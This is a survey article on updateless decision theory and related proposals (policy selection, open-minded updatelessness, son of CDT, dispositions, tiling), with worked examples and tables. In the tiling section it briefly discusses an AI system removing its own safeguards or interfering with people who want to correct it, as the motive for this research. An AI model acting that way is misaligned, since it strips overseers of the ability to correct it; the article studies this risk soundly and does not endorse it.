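| Mugging with a digit of π | pays | the digit is too hard to calculate in f(n) steps |
| Agent simulates predictor | takes one box | the predictor can repeat the first f(n) steps |
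| Termite letter | refuses to pay | the letter's sender predicts the policy |
| Troll Bridge | stops crossing | nothing, since it fails for any f that keeps growing |

In another of Demski's problems, an agent's creator ran it only after checking that it would plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting them to never having existed. Policy selection leads the agent to plant the flowers if it picks its policy before it has worked out that it exists. If its axioms include facts about itself, or if it starts with sensory data, it may know that it exists too early and refuse.

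Policy selection fails on Troll Bridge because the early stage will eventually have enough steps to find the Löb proof. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubted this and suggested checking what happens if a trader with 90% of the inductor's money favours crossing. Demski answered that such a trader would lose all its money as soon as the inductor saw a proof that crossing is bad, at least if the inductor adopts proved claims immediately, but agreed that someone should check the argument more carefully.

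The method doesn't specify how quickly f should grow. If it grows slowly, the agent also pays when the digit is fairly easy to calculate, but it takes longer to reach sensible policies and gives weight to stranger possibilities. If it grows quickly, the inductor's early beliefs may already include what the agent needed not to know. Demski calls policy selection a dirty trick for this reason. Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for muggings at the very beginning and decide then how to respond, but an inductor in its first state couldn't recognise one.

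Richard Ngo proposed adding a stage. The agent would use its beliefs after f(f(n)) steps to decide how to use its beliefs after f(n) steps, and then use the f(n) beliefs to decide how to use its final ones. Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on logical updatelessness, replied that they had tried this. More stages give more protection against learning something too early, but an even less informed version of the agent then makes the first decision. Soto thinks no general rule can pick the right moment, because the agent would already have to know which information it wanted to use. Demski would use human intuitions to decide what an agent should be updateless about. An AI that is too updateless could give up control to beings that people don't believe exist, while one that is too updateful could miss chances to cooperate.

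Even building an agent that is ignorant in the right way has proved difficult. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes a construction that failed because its agent was updateless about which mathematical theory is true, when it needed to be updateless about what computations return.

### Observations that no plan covers

Diffractor offers an explanation of why the problem of choosing a stopping time recurs. An agent can fix its response to a plannable observation in advance, by giving the observation an entry in its policy. An unplanned observation also affects what the agent does, but the policy has no entry for it. In the greenhouse, the barometer reading is plannable. The program's calculation that its best policy is worth 7 is unplanned, because a different result would have changed what the program did, yet its policy contains no response to the result.

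If the programmer added entries for the results of calculations, the agent would have to compare much larger policies. That would take further calculations, and no entry would cover their results either. Diffractor concludes that an agent can't plan its response to everything, because it can't find a good plan without learning things it hadn't planned for.

Diffractor still requires that the agent never do worse than it would have done by committing itself to an action on plannable information alone. The agent that simulates its predictor fails this test, because committing to take one box would have earned it $999,000 more. Diffractor tries to meet the requirement with UDT1.01, which applies the agent's latest estimates to every branch. Diffractor shows that, whatever mixture of methods an agent now uses after some plannable observation, a small shift towards UDT1.01 helps at least as much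 as a small shift towards any other method. The proof needs strong assumptions, and Diffractor couldn't directly plug a logical inductor into the algorithm.

### Possibilities the agent never considered

An agent's prior may also leave out a possibility altogether. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, study this with a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. The other driver moves first, after predicting Alice's policy. Alice gets 0 if she dares and the other driver swerves, −1 if she swerves and the other driver dares, and −10 if both dare. A normal driver swerves if Alice's policy is to dare whatever happens. A reckless driver always dares. If p is the prior probability that the driver is reckless, her two main policies are worth:

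| Alice's policy | Against a normal driver | Against a reckless driver | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 | −10 | −10p |
| Swerve if the other driver dares | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Alice should plan to swerve if p is above 1/10.

Now suppose that Alice has never thought of reckless drivers. She plans to dare, expecting the other driver to swerve, and thinks of reckless drivers only after she sees the other driver dare. A closed-minded updateless agent keeps to its plan and crashes. An open-minded one asks what prior it should have had at the outset if it had been aware of the new possibility, and follows the policy that is best under that prior. If Alice decides that p should have been 0.5, she compares −5 with −1 and swerves.

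This differs from updating. A normal driver would have swerved, so if Alice updated on what she sees, she would be almost certain that the driver is reckless. An open-minded Alice ignores that evidence and uses only the new prior. If she decides that p should have been 0.05, she compares −0.5 with −1 and dares, even though she is heading for a crash.

A normal driver can exploit Alice's open-mindedness. If the driver foresees that daring will make her think of reckless drivers and swerve, the driver will dare, and Alice will get −1 instead of the 0 she would have got by being stubborn. She could protect herself by refusing to revise her plan whenever a revision might be exploited, but then she would crash into every reckless driver. Macé and colleagues prefer the exploitable version, because it follows the best policy according to the prior that Alice now accepts. They leave open how she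 should choose that prior. She might treat the possibilities as equally likely, or consider what sort of evolution would have shaped the drivers she could meet.

### Demski's defence of open-mindedness

LessWrong's page *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes the idea more broadly, as allowing an agent's probabilities to change in some ways without letting it update fully on evidence. Demski defended it in 2024 with the example of a mugger who returns every week. Each time, the mugger asks for $100 because of the same coin toss. If the toss had gone the other way, the mugger would have handed over $10,000 every week. An agent using UDT pays every time, because its prior for the toss never changes. After 50 years it has given away about $260,000. Demski expects many people who would pay once to feel foolish by the hundredth week, and more so if a digit of π replaces the coin toss.

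Some readers felt no such discomfort, since the expected gain is as good in the hundredth week as in the first. Demski later found another example more persuasive. Suppose an agent using UDT has a prior that assigns probability one half to a world of lizards that richly reward agents for updating. The agent would refuse every mugger to please the lizards, even though it can see that it is on Earth. Agents need broad priors to learn about unfamiliar worlds, and a broad prior contains many such possibilities.

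Dai replied that an ordinary Bayesian agent could be just as badly misled if its prior made it confident that a god rewards people after death for not eating apples. On this view, the solution in both cases is a sensible prior. Demski thinks UDT has a harder problem. An updating agent can disregard the lizards once it has evidence that it is on Earth, but that evidence makes no difference to an updateless agent. Another reader suggested that lizards who reward some behaviour might be cancelled out by others who punish it, but Demski thought a perfect balance unlikely.

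One remedy would be to update the prior slowly. At time t, the agent would use UDT with a prior updated on everything it knew at some earlier time f(t), where f(t) grows without limit. It could then pay a mugger whose coin had only just landed, and would eventually stop paying for an old toss. Like policy selection, this leaves open how fast f should grow, and Demski doesn't present it as a firm rule.

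Demski also considers treating the possible worlds as parties to a bargain. Suppose the agent starts with $500, the mugger will ask for $100 five times on the same toss, and the agent maximises the product of its final wealth in the two worlds. Never paying gives 500 × 500 = 250,000. Paying once gives 400 × 10,500 = 4.2 million, paying twice gives 300 × 20,500 = 6.15 million, and paying three times gives 200 × 30,500 = 6.1 million. The agent should therefore pay only twice.

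The more fundamental argument is that nobody knows exactly which prior is right. Suppose programmers want an AI to use the human prior and have narrowed it down to two candidates. They would want the AI to find out which is correct and drop the other. Slepnev objected that ordinary UDT already allows this. If a long calculation determines which of two envelopes contains $100, an updateless agent with enough time will do the calculation and open the right envelope, because that is the best policy under its prior.

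Demski agreed about the envelopes but pointed to possibilities that care about what happens in other worlds, which he calls nosy neighbours. Let an AI be equally unsure whether rainbows or puppies are valuable, and let it find out before it acts. A world full of rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows are what matters, and a world full of puppies is worth 90 if puppies are. With Demski's assumption that a nosy neighbour cares about both worlds equally, the policies are worth:

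| Policy | If each possibility values only its own world | If each possibility values both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make whichever turns out to be valuable | 95 | 95 |

In the last column, the AI makes rainbows even after finding out that only puppies matter. Slepnev asked for a realistic case where such a possibility makes sense. Demski answered that a person might care about mathematical facts, some of which describe other worlds. But he also said that broad priors contain a lot of nonsense, which is hard to exclude without learning.

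### Partial updatelessness

In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Soto argues that an agent faces the same trade-off with every piece of information. If it works out a digit of π and lets this affect its later choices, it can do better wherever the digit matters. But the version of the agent that finds an even digit and the version that would have found an odd one may then work against each other, and the agent loses the $4,950 that their cooperation was worth. An agent can also be partially updateless in many ways, by updating on some kinds of information and not others. These agents can't all be ranked from less to more updateless, since one might update on coins but not digits while another does the reverse.

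An agent that knew exactly what was coming could avoid the trade-off. If the digit would be useful only as an answer on a television quiz, the agent could commit itself to calculating it there and forgetting it afterwards. If only one mugger would ever ask about the digit, the agent could commit itself to paying that mugger and use the digit freely elsewhere. But agents can rarely foresee every situation they will meet or how each fact will be useful. Learning everything and then deciding which facts to use also doesn't help, because that decision either depends on the facts, so they have already influenced the agent, or follows a plan the agent made without knowing them.

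Yudkowsky disputes this picture in a reply to Soto, arguing that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information unless another agent sets out to punish it for knowing something. For an updateless agent, learning means responding to new information as its earlier self would have wanted, so it can know the digit and still pay.

Soto accepts that an agent that has a prior and only wants to maximise expected utility under that prior should be updateless, but objects that such agents will probably do worse on average in complex environments, because they remain trapped by bad priors and fail to coordinate with one another. Yudkowsky's answer works for anything the agent's policy already covers. It works less well for Diffractor's unplanned observations, since a bounded agent has to think before it knows what its earlier self would have wanted, and the result depends on how much it thinks.

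### Races to commit

The trade-off is most dangerous when several agents try to influence one another. Suppose one driver in a game of Chicken waits to see what the other does, and swerves only if the other dares. If the other driver knows this, they can safely dare. Committing first is therefore better, and Macé and colleagues quote an earlier post on such races: "the first one to throw out their steering wheel wins."

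Thinking can harm an agent as much as looking can. A driver who considers what the other is likely to do may conclude that the other will dare, and then the best response is to swerve. A driver who fears this may prefer to commit before thinking further. With the payoffs from Alice's game, suppose each driver is 95% sure that the other will give way to a commitment. Committing to dare has an expected value of 0.05 × (−10) = −0.5, while waiting and being exploited is worth −1, so both commit and both get −10. Demski describes two UDT agents in this position as in "a race to make the most uninformed decision."

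This outcome depends on the drivers' priors. If each had thought there was more than a 10% chance that the other would not give way, neither would have committed. Soto isn't sure how common such optimistic priors are, and thinks agents may recognise early that most thinking about strategy is safe. The worry is about agents that notice the race while their beliefs are still unreasonable. Macé and colleagues have the same concern about early AI systems, which might commit before they have even conceived of, say, what their opponents consider fair. An open-minded system could revise its commitment later, but that would make the commitment less of a deterrent. They note that an open-minded agent might therefore want to become closed-minded if other agents could predict a fixed plan more easily.

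Soto doubts that intelligence alone will let agents coordinate and avoid these conflicts, though some people expect this of superintelligent agents. A cleverer agent also faces cleverer opponents, whose reactions are harder to foresee. It is also unclear which agents competition would favour. Agents that stake everything on their priors may ruin themselves, like gamblers who always maximise their expected winnings, while agents that always adapt to others may be exploited and lose their resources.

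A commitment also achieves nothing unless others can predict it. One of Soto's readers pointed out that prediction takes computing power, and that an agent can increase the amount needed to predict it, for instance by letting its choice depend on an obscure detail of its own history or on a random number. This makes the agent harder to exploit, but it also gives up the benefits of being predictable, including the $1,000,000 that a weak predictor leaves for an agent it can tell will take one box.

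## Does rewriting one's own program achieve the same as updateless choice?

A CDT agent can see that commitments are valuable, and if it can edit its own code, it can make them by writing a program that will later carry them out. Several proposals build on this idea by using an ordinary decision theory to choose a program, a disposition or a commitment instead of a single act. If one of these proposals gave the same results as UDT, an agent would not need a theory in which its choice influences a prediction somebody has already made.

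### A CDT agent that rewrites itself

Decision theorists call the program that a CDT agent would write for itself "son of CDT". According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, a CDT agent writes such a program if it can code a new agent and expects that agent to face Newcomb's problem.

An agent that rewrote its code separately for each predictor it knew of would be unprepared for Nesov's mugger, who gives no warning. It does better to write a single general instruction, which also covers predictors it has never thought of: "From now on, follow whichever policy I now expect to cause the best results if I adopt it."

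Suppose the agent rewrites itself at 7am and faces Newcomb's problem at noon. The predictor is perfect, and it makes its forecast by scanning the agent's code at a time the agent knows. If the scan happens at 8am, the predictor reads the new code, so the choice of successor causes the forecast:

A successor that takes one box: $1,000,000

A successor that takes both: $1,000

If the predictor scans the CDT agent after the agent rewrites itself at 7am, the agent writes a successor that takes one box. But if the scan happened at 6am, the rewrite can't causally affect the forecast. Taking both boxes then looks better by $1,000 however likely the opaque box is to be full, so the agent writes a successor that takes both. The predictor foresaw this and left the opaque box empty, so the successor gets $1,000. Even if the agent knows that the predictor foresaw the rewrite, CDT requires it to give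 the box the same chance of being full whichever successor it writes.

A UDT agent takes one box in both cases and gets $1,000,000 each time, because the forecast depends on its policy no matter when the scan happens.

If the successor will never learn whether the scan came before or after the rewrite, the agent has to write one answer for both cases. Let s be the probability that the scan comes after the rewrite. Compared with a two-boxing successor, a one-boxing successor gains $999,000 if the scan comes after and loses $1,000 if it comes before, for an expected gain of 1,000,000s − 1,000 dollars. The agent therefore writes a one-boxing successor if s is above 0.001. Son of CDT wrongly two-boxes only when the agent is nearly certain that the scan came before the rewrite.

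The time of day matters only because it determines what the rewrite can cause. The new code also can't affect a predictor that starts work at 8am from a backup saved at 6am, or a copy of the agent that left at 6am. Suppose both copies rewrite themselves at 7am and then play the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other. Neither copy's rewrite causes the other's, so each writes a successor that defects, and each gets $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. If the agent had rewritten itself before copying itself, and cared about the total payoff, it would have written a successor that cooperates. Two UDT agents with the same code cooperate whether the copying or the rewriting comes first.

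In counterfactual mugging, what son of CDT does depends on what had already happened by the time of the rewrite. With stakes of $10 and $100:

| What has happened by 7am | Son of CDT, asked to pay | UDT, asked to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | pays | pays |
| The coin has landed, but the agent hasn't seen it and the predictor hasn't read the code | pays | pays |
| The agent has seen heads | refuses | pays |
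| The predictor has already read the code | refuses | pays |

In the first two rows, the agent at 7am gives a policy of paying an expected value of $45, as an updateless agent does. In the third, it has already discarded the tails world. In the fourth, it still gives tails a probability of 0.5, but it thinks its new code can't affect the reward, so paying looks like an expected loss of $5.

A blackmailer with the 6am code can exploit the same gap. Suppose the blackmailer can release a virus that will cost the agent $150,000 unless the agent pays $100,000, and will release it only if confident of being paid. At 7am, the CDT agent treats the blackmailer's judgement as settled. If the virus comes, a successor that pays loses $50,000 less than one that refuses, so the agent writes one that pays. The blackmailer foresees this and releases the virus. Soares and Fallenstein used a similar problem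 to show that a CDT agent still gives in to some blackmail after rewriting itself. A UDT agent has a policy of refusing, so the blackmailer doesn't release the virus.

### Why the split policy is stable

In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky argues that the successor won't rewrite itself again, even though it loses $999,000 whenever the scan came before 7am. The successor reasons in a timeless or updateless way about anything its code physically affects after 7am, and in the CDT way about earlier events and correlations that come from a shared origin. Becoming a full UDT agent would change only how it handles the second group. Because it uses CDT to assess those cases, it concludes that the change can't affect a predictor who has already acted and would cost $1,000 in each such problem, so it keeps its code.

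Yudkowsky was replying to Gary Drescher, who had proposed meta-circular decision theory. Drescher's starting point was that any agent has to ignore some facts when it imagines an action it may not take. In Newcomb's problem, for example, it may hold the contents of the box fixed or work them out afresh for each action. Meta-circular decision theory has the agent choose which facts to ignore:

1. The agent considers the various sets of facts it could leave out.
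2. For each set, it works out which action it would then choose, and how well things would turn out.
3. It adopts the set that leads to the best outcome.
4. It repeats the process with the new set until its choice of action stops changing.

Drescher allowed the agent to approximate this if it could not do the full calculation. The proposal is attractive because nobody has to choose between CDT and its rivals in advance, since the agent would find out which way of reasoning serves it best.

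Yudkowsky's objection is that step 2 already needs a decision theory. To say how well things would turn out if the agent ignored a certain fact, one has to say what depends on its ignoring that fact. A CDT agent answers by CDT, and so ends with the split policy. Other starting points may lead to other endpoints, or to a cycle with no endpoint. Here is where three theories lead if the agent rewrites itself at 7am:

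| Theory at 7am | Newcomb's problem, scanned at 8am | Newcomb's problem, scanned at 6am | Mugging, heads already seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | one box | both boxes | refuses |
| EDT | one box | one box | refuses |
| UDT | one box | one box | pays |

After a 6am scan, the EDT agent takes one box if it hasn't looked inside, because writing a one-boxing successor is good evidence that the predictor foresaw one-boxing. It refuses the mugger because it has already updated on heads. Rewriting does help with the termite letter, since before any letter comes the agent can see that a policy of refusing costs less, and it writes a successor that refuses.

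Yudkowsky therefore regarded meta-circular reasoning as a test for theories, and not yet as a theory itself. Drescher agreed that the proposal was "hastily specified and too simpleminded to be correct." The split policy also passes the test, so the fact that an agent would keep its own program is weak evidence that the program is good. The same is true of UDT agents, and the claim that they would keep their code needs its own proof.

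Nesov, in the comments on *Towards a New Decision Theory*, instead described the rewritten agent as having an ideal decision theory but distorted preferences. It acts as if it wanted to get only $1,000 from any Newcomb problem set before a certain midnight. Yudkowsky found this description confusing, because if every loss can count as a strange preference, no agent ever loses. But Nesov's description explains why the defect lasts. A capable agent looks for better ways to achieve its goals and has no reason to change those goals. If the rewrite fixes the distortion in place, later improvements in the agent's reasoning won't remove it.

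### Doing what one's creator would want

Dai reached a related proposal from a puzzle in the same comments, in which two people each design an AI. The AIs face Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and similar tests, then play a single Prisoner's Dilemma against each other without seeing each other's code. Each designer receives their own AI's total score. Dai assumed that two people in this position would defect, and would want their AIs to do the same. But the AIs would cooperate if each knew the other followed TDT, so a designer who used TDT would have to add an exception for the last game.

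To avoid exceptions, Dai suggested a single rule, "do what my creator would want me to do," which one reader called "pass the buck" decision theory. The agent returns the output its creator would have entered in the giant table of best outputs, given the creator's beliefs, values and decision theory at the time of coding. A creator who expected the mugger to come later would have entered "pay", so the agent pays.

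The rule gives the agent whatever choices its creator would make under the creator's own decision theory. Dai conjectured that an agent whose creator followed TDT would act as a TDT agent does, and that one whose creator followed CDT would take one box in Newcomb's problem but defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The agent with a CDT creator would also have the same gap as son of CDT. Another reader imagined that the mugger had made its prediction before the creator began to write. A CDT creator would conclude that no entry in the table could affect that prediction, and would enter "refuse". Dai accepted that the agent would then refuse.

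Dai nevertheless thought that such an agent could do at least as well as a TDT agent in the same world, provided that nobody could tell them apart before the Prisoner's Dilemma. Among cooperators, it would collect $1,001,000 by defecting, while a TDT agent would collect $1,000,000. But if every agent were like it, each would get $1,000, less than each would get in a world of TDT agents.

Yudkowsky replied that the two designers' decisions already depend on each other, because both are working out the sensible thing to do in the same situation. A TDT agent would also consider how likely the other designer was to have slipped in an exception, and would defect if this seemed likely. A designer can therefore get the extra $1,000 only if the opponent doesn't suspect an exception. Dai described a designer whose brain lesion makes him unknowingly program his AI to defect, and who therefore beats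 everyone else. A reader answered that this designer just got lucky.

The rule also needs a definition of "creator". If an earlier agent with different beliefs built the creator, it isn't clear whose table the agent should reconstruct. The reader who raised this pointed out that an agent also creates its own later states, so a theory shouldn't treat past selves and creators differently. Following the chain of creators back as far as possible leads to UDT's unresolved question of how early to set the prior. Stopping at the most recent creator makes the agent's choices depend on when somebody last wrote its code.

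Nesov objected that human creators run on brains, not on a decision theory. Dai suggested that the agent could approximate its creator with a range of possible decision theories, priors and utility functions. The agent's behaviour would then depend on how well it understood its creator, and a designer inclined to take both boxes would pass that inclination on to the agent.

### Dispositions and commitments

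David Gauthier argued in the 1980s that an agent should act on the dispositions that are best to have. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances, such as keeping promises. Justin Fisher's *Disposition-Based Decision Theory* identifies problems in Gauthier's formulation and defends a revised version against CDT.

On Fisher's version, the agent asks which disposition would have been best to have at a "critical point", the last natural opportunity to shape its dispositions before the problem began. In Newcomb's problem, the critical point must come before the predictor fills the box. If the predictor scans the agent at 6am, the critical point is earlier than 6am, and a disposition at that point to take one box would have caused the predictor to fill the box. So Fisher's agent takes one box after either scan. It can work out at noon which disposition would have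 been best, so it doesn't need to have rewritten itself or thought about predictors beforehand.

It is hard to decide where to place the critical point. Suppose the predictor took a snapshot of the universe a billion years ago and calculated the agent's choice from that. No moment in the agent's life is early enough for its dispositions to affect the snapshot. A defender can move the critical point back to before the snapshot and count the universe's tendency to produce such an agent as part of the agent's disposition. But then the agent must know that the snapshot matters before it can place the critical point. UDT also has trouble finding such dependence, but it doesn't have to choose a critical point.

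Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* develops a form of CDT that also needs no rewriting. It keeps the causal reading of "if" but applies it to policies. Predictors and simulations respond to how the agent would act in a given situation, so its policy can be a cause of what they do. Barnett's agent refuses to condition on some of its observations. Barnett admits that this is counterintuitive, but argues that the theory couldn't otherwise take account of predictors, and that the refusal is an advantage when an agent needs to give reliable assurances, as Parfit's hitchhiker does. The theory also needs an account of what a policy is and when it exists. If the policy has existed for as long as the agent has, a 6am scan comes after it and the agent takes one box. If a new policy begins with the 7am rewrite, the 6am scan comes too early for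 that policy to affect it.

A more recent reading treats UDT as a commitment to one's past self. Nearly everyone agrees that it would be worth binding oneself in advance to pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. An agent could therefore make one general commitment now to always do what it would have been best to have committed itself to. It can work out exactly what this covers as cases arise. In the city, such an agent pays out of loyalty to the self who was in the desert, even if it thinks that paying is irrational. This makes UDT's advice easier to accept, since the agent needn't believe that it influences the past.

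A CDT agent that rewrites its own program will choose as UDT advises only if its commitment also covers predictions made before the rewrite. At 7am, the agent has good reason to commit to one-boxing for predictors who will scan it later. It has no reason to include predictors who scanned it at 6am, because it calculates that doing so would lose it $1,000 and gain it nothing. An agent that includes them anyway must have some other reason, such as believing that its choice and the 6am forecast depend on each other, but then it has already accepted the part of UDT that the commitment was supposed to replace.

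The date of a commitment may not matter for people, because hardly anyone has ever been predicted in enough detail for it to make a difference. It is more likely to matter for programs, because anyone who kept a copy from before the rewrite can run it and work out what the later version will do.

### When an agent gains computing power

Rewriting one's own program and choosing updatelessly are most alike in an agent whose computing power grows, as in Demski's policy selection. The early agent chooses how the later agent will respond to the later agent's longer calculations. This makes the later agent updateless about those calculations and also, by definition, the successor that the early agent wrote.

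On this account, logical updatelessness and "son of X" describe the same program, where X is the theory the early agent uses to choose. If X is CDT, the agent will ignore forecasts made before the choice, whereas with EDT it will take them into account. Choosing early determines which beliefs the agent uses, while X determines what it counts as depending on its choice. An agent can be completely updateless about its observations and still take both boxes if it thinks none of its policies could affect the forecast.

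Describing an agent as the son of X also makes it hard to understand. To predict what it will do, we have to work out what program X would write and then what that program would do. Someone who found CDT convincing might have no independent reason to like its successor. One answer is that if we trust X's decisions, we should trust its decision to replace itself, and if we don't, we shouldn't build X. This would be enough if X's standards were the right ones, but the CDT agent's choice at 7am is faultless only by CDT's standards, which leave out the 6am forecast.

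The proposals compare as follows:

| Approach | Must the agent foresee the problem? | Must the rewriting cause the prediction? | Whose prior counts? | What must it compute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Son of CDT | only if it writes separate patches | yes | the agent's at the time of the rewrite | a successor, which can leave most of the work for later |
| What the creator would want | no | yes, if the creator follows CDT | the creator's at the time of coding | the creator's best entry for each input |
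| Meta-circular theory | no | yes, if the agent starts from CDT | the agent's when it reflects | the results of ignoring each set of facts, until the choice is stable |
| Disposition-based theory | no | no, but an earlier disposition must | the agent's at the critical point | the best disposition and the critical point |
| Commitment to one's past self | no | no, if the commitment covers earlier predictions | that of the self before the problem began | what that self would have committed to |
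| UDT 1.1 | no | no, since logical dependence is enough | the original prior | the best of 2ⁿ policies, for n observations and two actions |

Rewriting doesn't avoid the difficulty in the last row. A CDT agent writing out its successor's response to every observation would have to search the same enormous set of policies. In practice it would write a program that works out its responses as they are needed. That program would face the same difficulties as UDT agents, except that it could ignore every dependence that doesn't run through the rewrite.

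### Rewards for being irrational

Even when rewriting and UDT lead to the same act, many philosophers deny that this counts in favour of the act. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* argues that an irrational agent can receive outside rewards for its dispositions without its later actions becoming more reasonable.

Suppose an eccentric offers $1,000,000 to any agent whose code, when scanned at 8am, always picks the option that comes first alphabetically. A CDT agent should rewrite itself at 7am to collect the money. That evening, someone offers its successor a choice between five dollars and ten dollars, and it takes the five. The rewrite was worth $999,995 overall, but this doesn't make it rational to prefer five dollars to ten. Similarly, the $999,000 that a CDT agent gains by becoming a one-boxer before the scan doesn't show that it is rational to decline the $1,000 at noon.

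The argument is against Yudkowsky's method of first looking at which agents end up with the most money and then inferring from them what is reasonable. In a well-known example, Irene takes one box and gets rich, while Rachel takes both and doesn't. Rachel need not envy Irene's choice, because the boxes were already filled and Irene would have done better to take both. Rachel can envy the disposition that led the predictor to fill Irene's box and still think that acting on it was a mistake.

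Some critics go further and hold that decision theory is only about which decisions are sensible, not which dispositions are desirable or how to program an AI. *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* quotes this position and replies that it wins the argument by definition. Barnett also separates the question of what an ideally rational agent would do from the question of what to program into an AI, but takes both seriously. A programmer may dismiss a problem that the AI will never meet, but a theory of ideal rationality must still address it. The gap in son of CDT is therefore a practical risk for a programmer, depending on who has the old code, but its force as an objection to CDT as a theory of rationality doesn't depend on whether a 6am scan ever happens.

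Defenders of UDT reply that the eccentric and the predictor reward different things. The eccentric pays agents for how they reason, so an agent that compared outcomes and happened to make the same choices as one that chose alphabetically would get nothing. An agent can't win this prize while following a theory that weighs outcomes, so a UDT agent would also rewrite itself. Newcomb's predictor pays any agent it expects to take one box, whatever the agent's reasons. Newcomb's problem is therefore fair in the sense that matters to UDT, since any two agents with the same policy get the same result. An agent can win by reasoning well about its policy, so the prize doesn't reward irrationality.

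Suppose the eccentric instead paid $1,000,000 to any agent that would take five dollars over ten that evening, for whatever reason. A UDT agent would take the five dollars because doing so is part of its best policy, even if the eccentric had scanned it before it heard of the offer. A CDT agent would take the five dollars only if it could rewrite itself before the scan.

A defender of CDT can still ask why fairness should be defined in terms of policies, since agents with different policies already face different sums of money when they reach the boxes. Fairness could instead require that everyone who takes the same act from the same position gets the same result. A fair comparison of Irene and Rachel would then have to give them the same boxes, and two-boxing would win by $1,000 every time. Each side can define fairness in a way that supports the answer it began with, so appealing to fairness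 can't settle whether to judge the rationality of acts or of policies.

The argument from rewriting can't persuade a CDT agent to take one box in the 6am case. Drescher observed that people who come to accept TDT need to be persuaded that acting on it is for the best, even if a predictor took its snapshot of them before they were persuaded. The benefits of becoming a one-boxer can't persuade the CDT agent of this, because by CDT's reasoning it is too late to receive them. The agent would need a reason to think that taking one box is the right act even now, which is the point on which CDT and UDT disagree.

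## Would an updateless agent leave its own program unchanged?

A CDT agent that can edit its own code turns itself into son of CDT. A UDT agent should have no such reason to change, because according to LessWrong it already behaves as if it had made every commitment it would have liked to make. In one LessWrong example, Alice threatens to track Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. Suppose Bob can tell whether she would retaliate, and is certain to steal $50 if she wouldn't but has only a 1% chance of stealing it if she would. Retaliating costs Alice the equivalent of $200 on top of the stolen $50, so a policy of retaliating costs her 0.01 × $250 = $2.50 on average, compared with $50 for a policy of letting it go.

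A CDT agent in Alice's place would not retaliate after Bob steals, so before the theft it would pay up to $47.50 to rewrite itself into an agent that would. A UDT agent would retaliate anyway, so it would gain nothing from the rewrite. One example doesn't prove that UDT agents always leave their programs unchanged, and Demski knew of no published theorem to that effect before 2025.

### Tiling and trust

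A property tiles if an agent that has it does not want to remove it from its later self, so the property repeats over time like tiles across a floor. *Understanding Trust*, which Demski wrote with Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, divides an agent into moments that each make a single decision. An earlier moment trusts a later one if it can modify the later one and doesn't prefer to. Trust therefore depends on which modifications are available, since an agent that can change nothing important about itself has little reason to prefer a modification.

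A property rarely tiles by itself. Whether the greenhouse program would keep a rule against opening the roof in storms depends on what else it values and how it makes decisions, so a tiling theorem has to cover the agent's whole design.

Demski and his co-authors consider a theory that recommends its own replacement to be in some sense inconsistent. Nobody can both keep following CDT and take its advice to stop, although CDT doesn't contradict itself the way a false proof does. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski writes that this test rules out most existing decision theories. Passing it isn't enough, though, since son of CDT passes.

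Demski's motive is practical. If an AI system would remove its safeguards given the chance, its makers have to make sure it never gets the chance. The same definition of trust applies between different agents, for example when people decide whether to leave an AI's choices alone, or when an AI decides whether to interfere with people who want to correct it.

### Trusting a successor by proof

The first research on tiling dealt with agents that act only on proofs. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the main difficulty in 2013, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Suppose an agent takes an action only if PA proves that the action is safe, and it is thinking of building a successor that follows the same rule. The successor will meet situations that the agent can't foresee, so the agent can't check its actions one by one. It needs a general argument:

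1. The successor will take an action only if PA proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever PA proves to be safe is safe.
3. So everything the successor does will be safe.

PA can't justify step 2. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "if PA proves that this action is safe, then the action is safe" only for actions that PA already proves safe. The agent therefore can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does, including its own future self.

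The agent could instead reason in a stronger system, PA plus an axiom that PA's proofs are trustworthy, and approve a successor that uses PA alone. But that successor could approve only agents that use something weaker still. If an agent started with ten such axioms, each stating that the proofs of the system below it are trustworthy, its successor after ten generations would have only PA.

A program that accepts only successors it can prove safe may be unable to prove itself safe, but a small change to its rule can sometimes make the proof possible. *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) gives an example, adapted from a problem of Slepnev's.

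Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent that maximises expected utility only has to expect that leaving its successor alone will turn out at least as well as changing it, rather than prove that each of the successor's actions is safe. Armstrong didn't develop this into a tiling theorem, but Demski has since lost interest in the proof-based approach because probabilistic results seem strong enough and need "much less suspicious-looking solutions". Using probabilities doesn't avoid every difficulty, however, since Löb's theorem also caused a problem for the probabilistic agent at the troll's bridge.

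### Rewriting as part of a policy

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport model self-modification as an action like any other. Each self-modifying action overwrites certain entries in the agent's policy, and each has a harmless counterpart that looks the same from outside but leaves the program unchanged. For example, if a robot can alter its own circuits with a soldering iron, the harmless counterpart is pretending to solder.

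Suppose the greenhouse program can solder its circuits in the morning so that it will open the roof in the evening. Consider this policy:

- Morning: solder.
- Evening: close the roof.

The program will in fact open the roof, because the soldering overwrites the evening entry. To find what Demski and his co-authors call the effective policy, one replaces the soldering with its double and writes in the new evening entry:

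- Morning: pretend to solder.
- Evening: open the roof.

Nobody watching the greenhouse could tell these policies apart. If a new entry is itself a self-modifying action, one repeats the step until no self-modifying actions are left. The model excludes problems in which the repetition would go on forever or the result would depend on the order of the steps. It also assumes that rewriting always works, and it has no actions that let the agent inspect its current policy before deciding what to change.

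The theorem for UDT 1.1 also assumes policy fairness, meaning that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. Under Yudkowsky's idea of fairness, a problem may punish agents for walking east, since they could walk another way, but not for running on a particular kind of processor or being written in C++. Every tiling theorem seems to need such an assumption, because any agent that wanted money would solder if somebody paid $1,000,000 for real soldering and could detect pretence.

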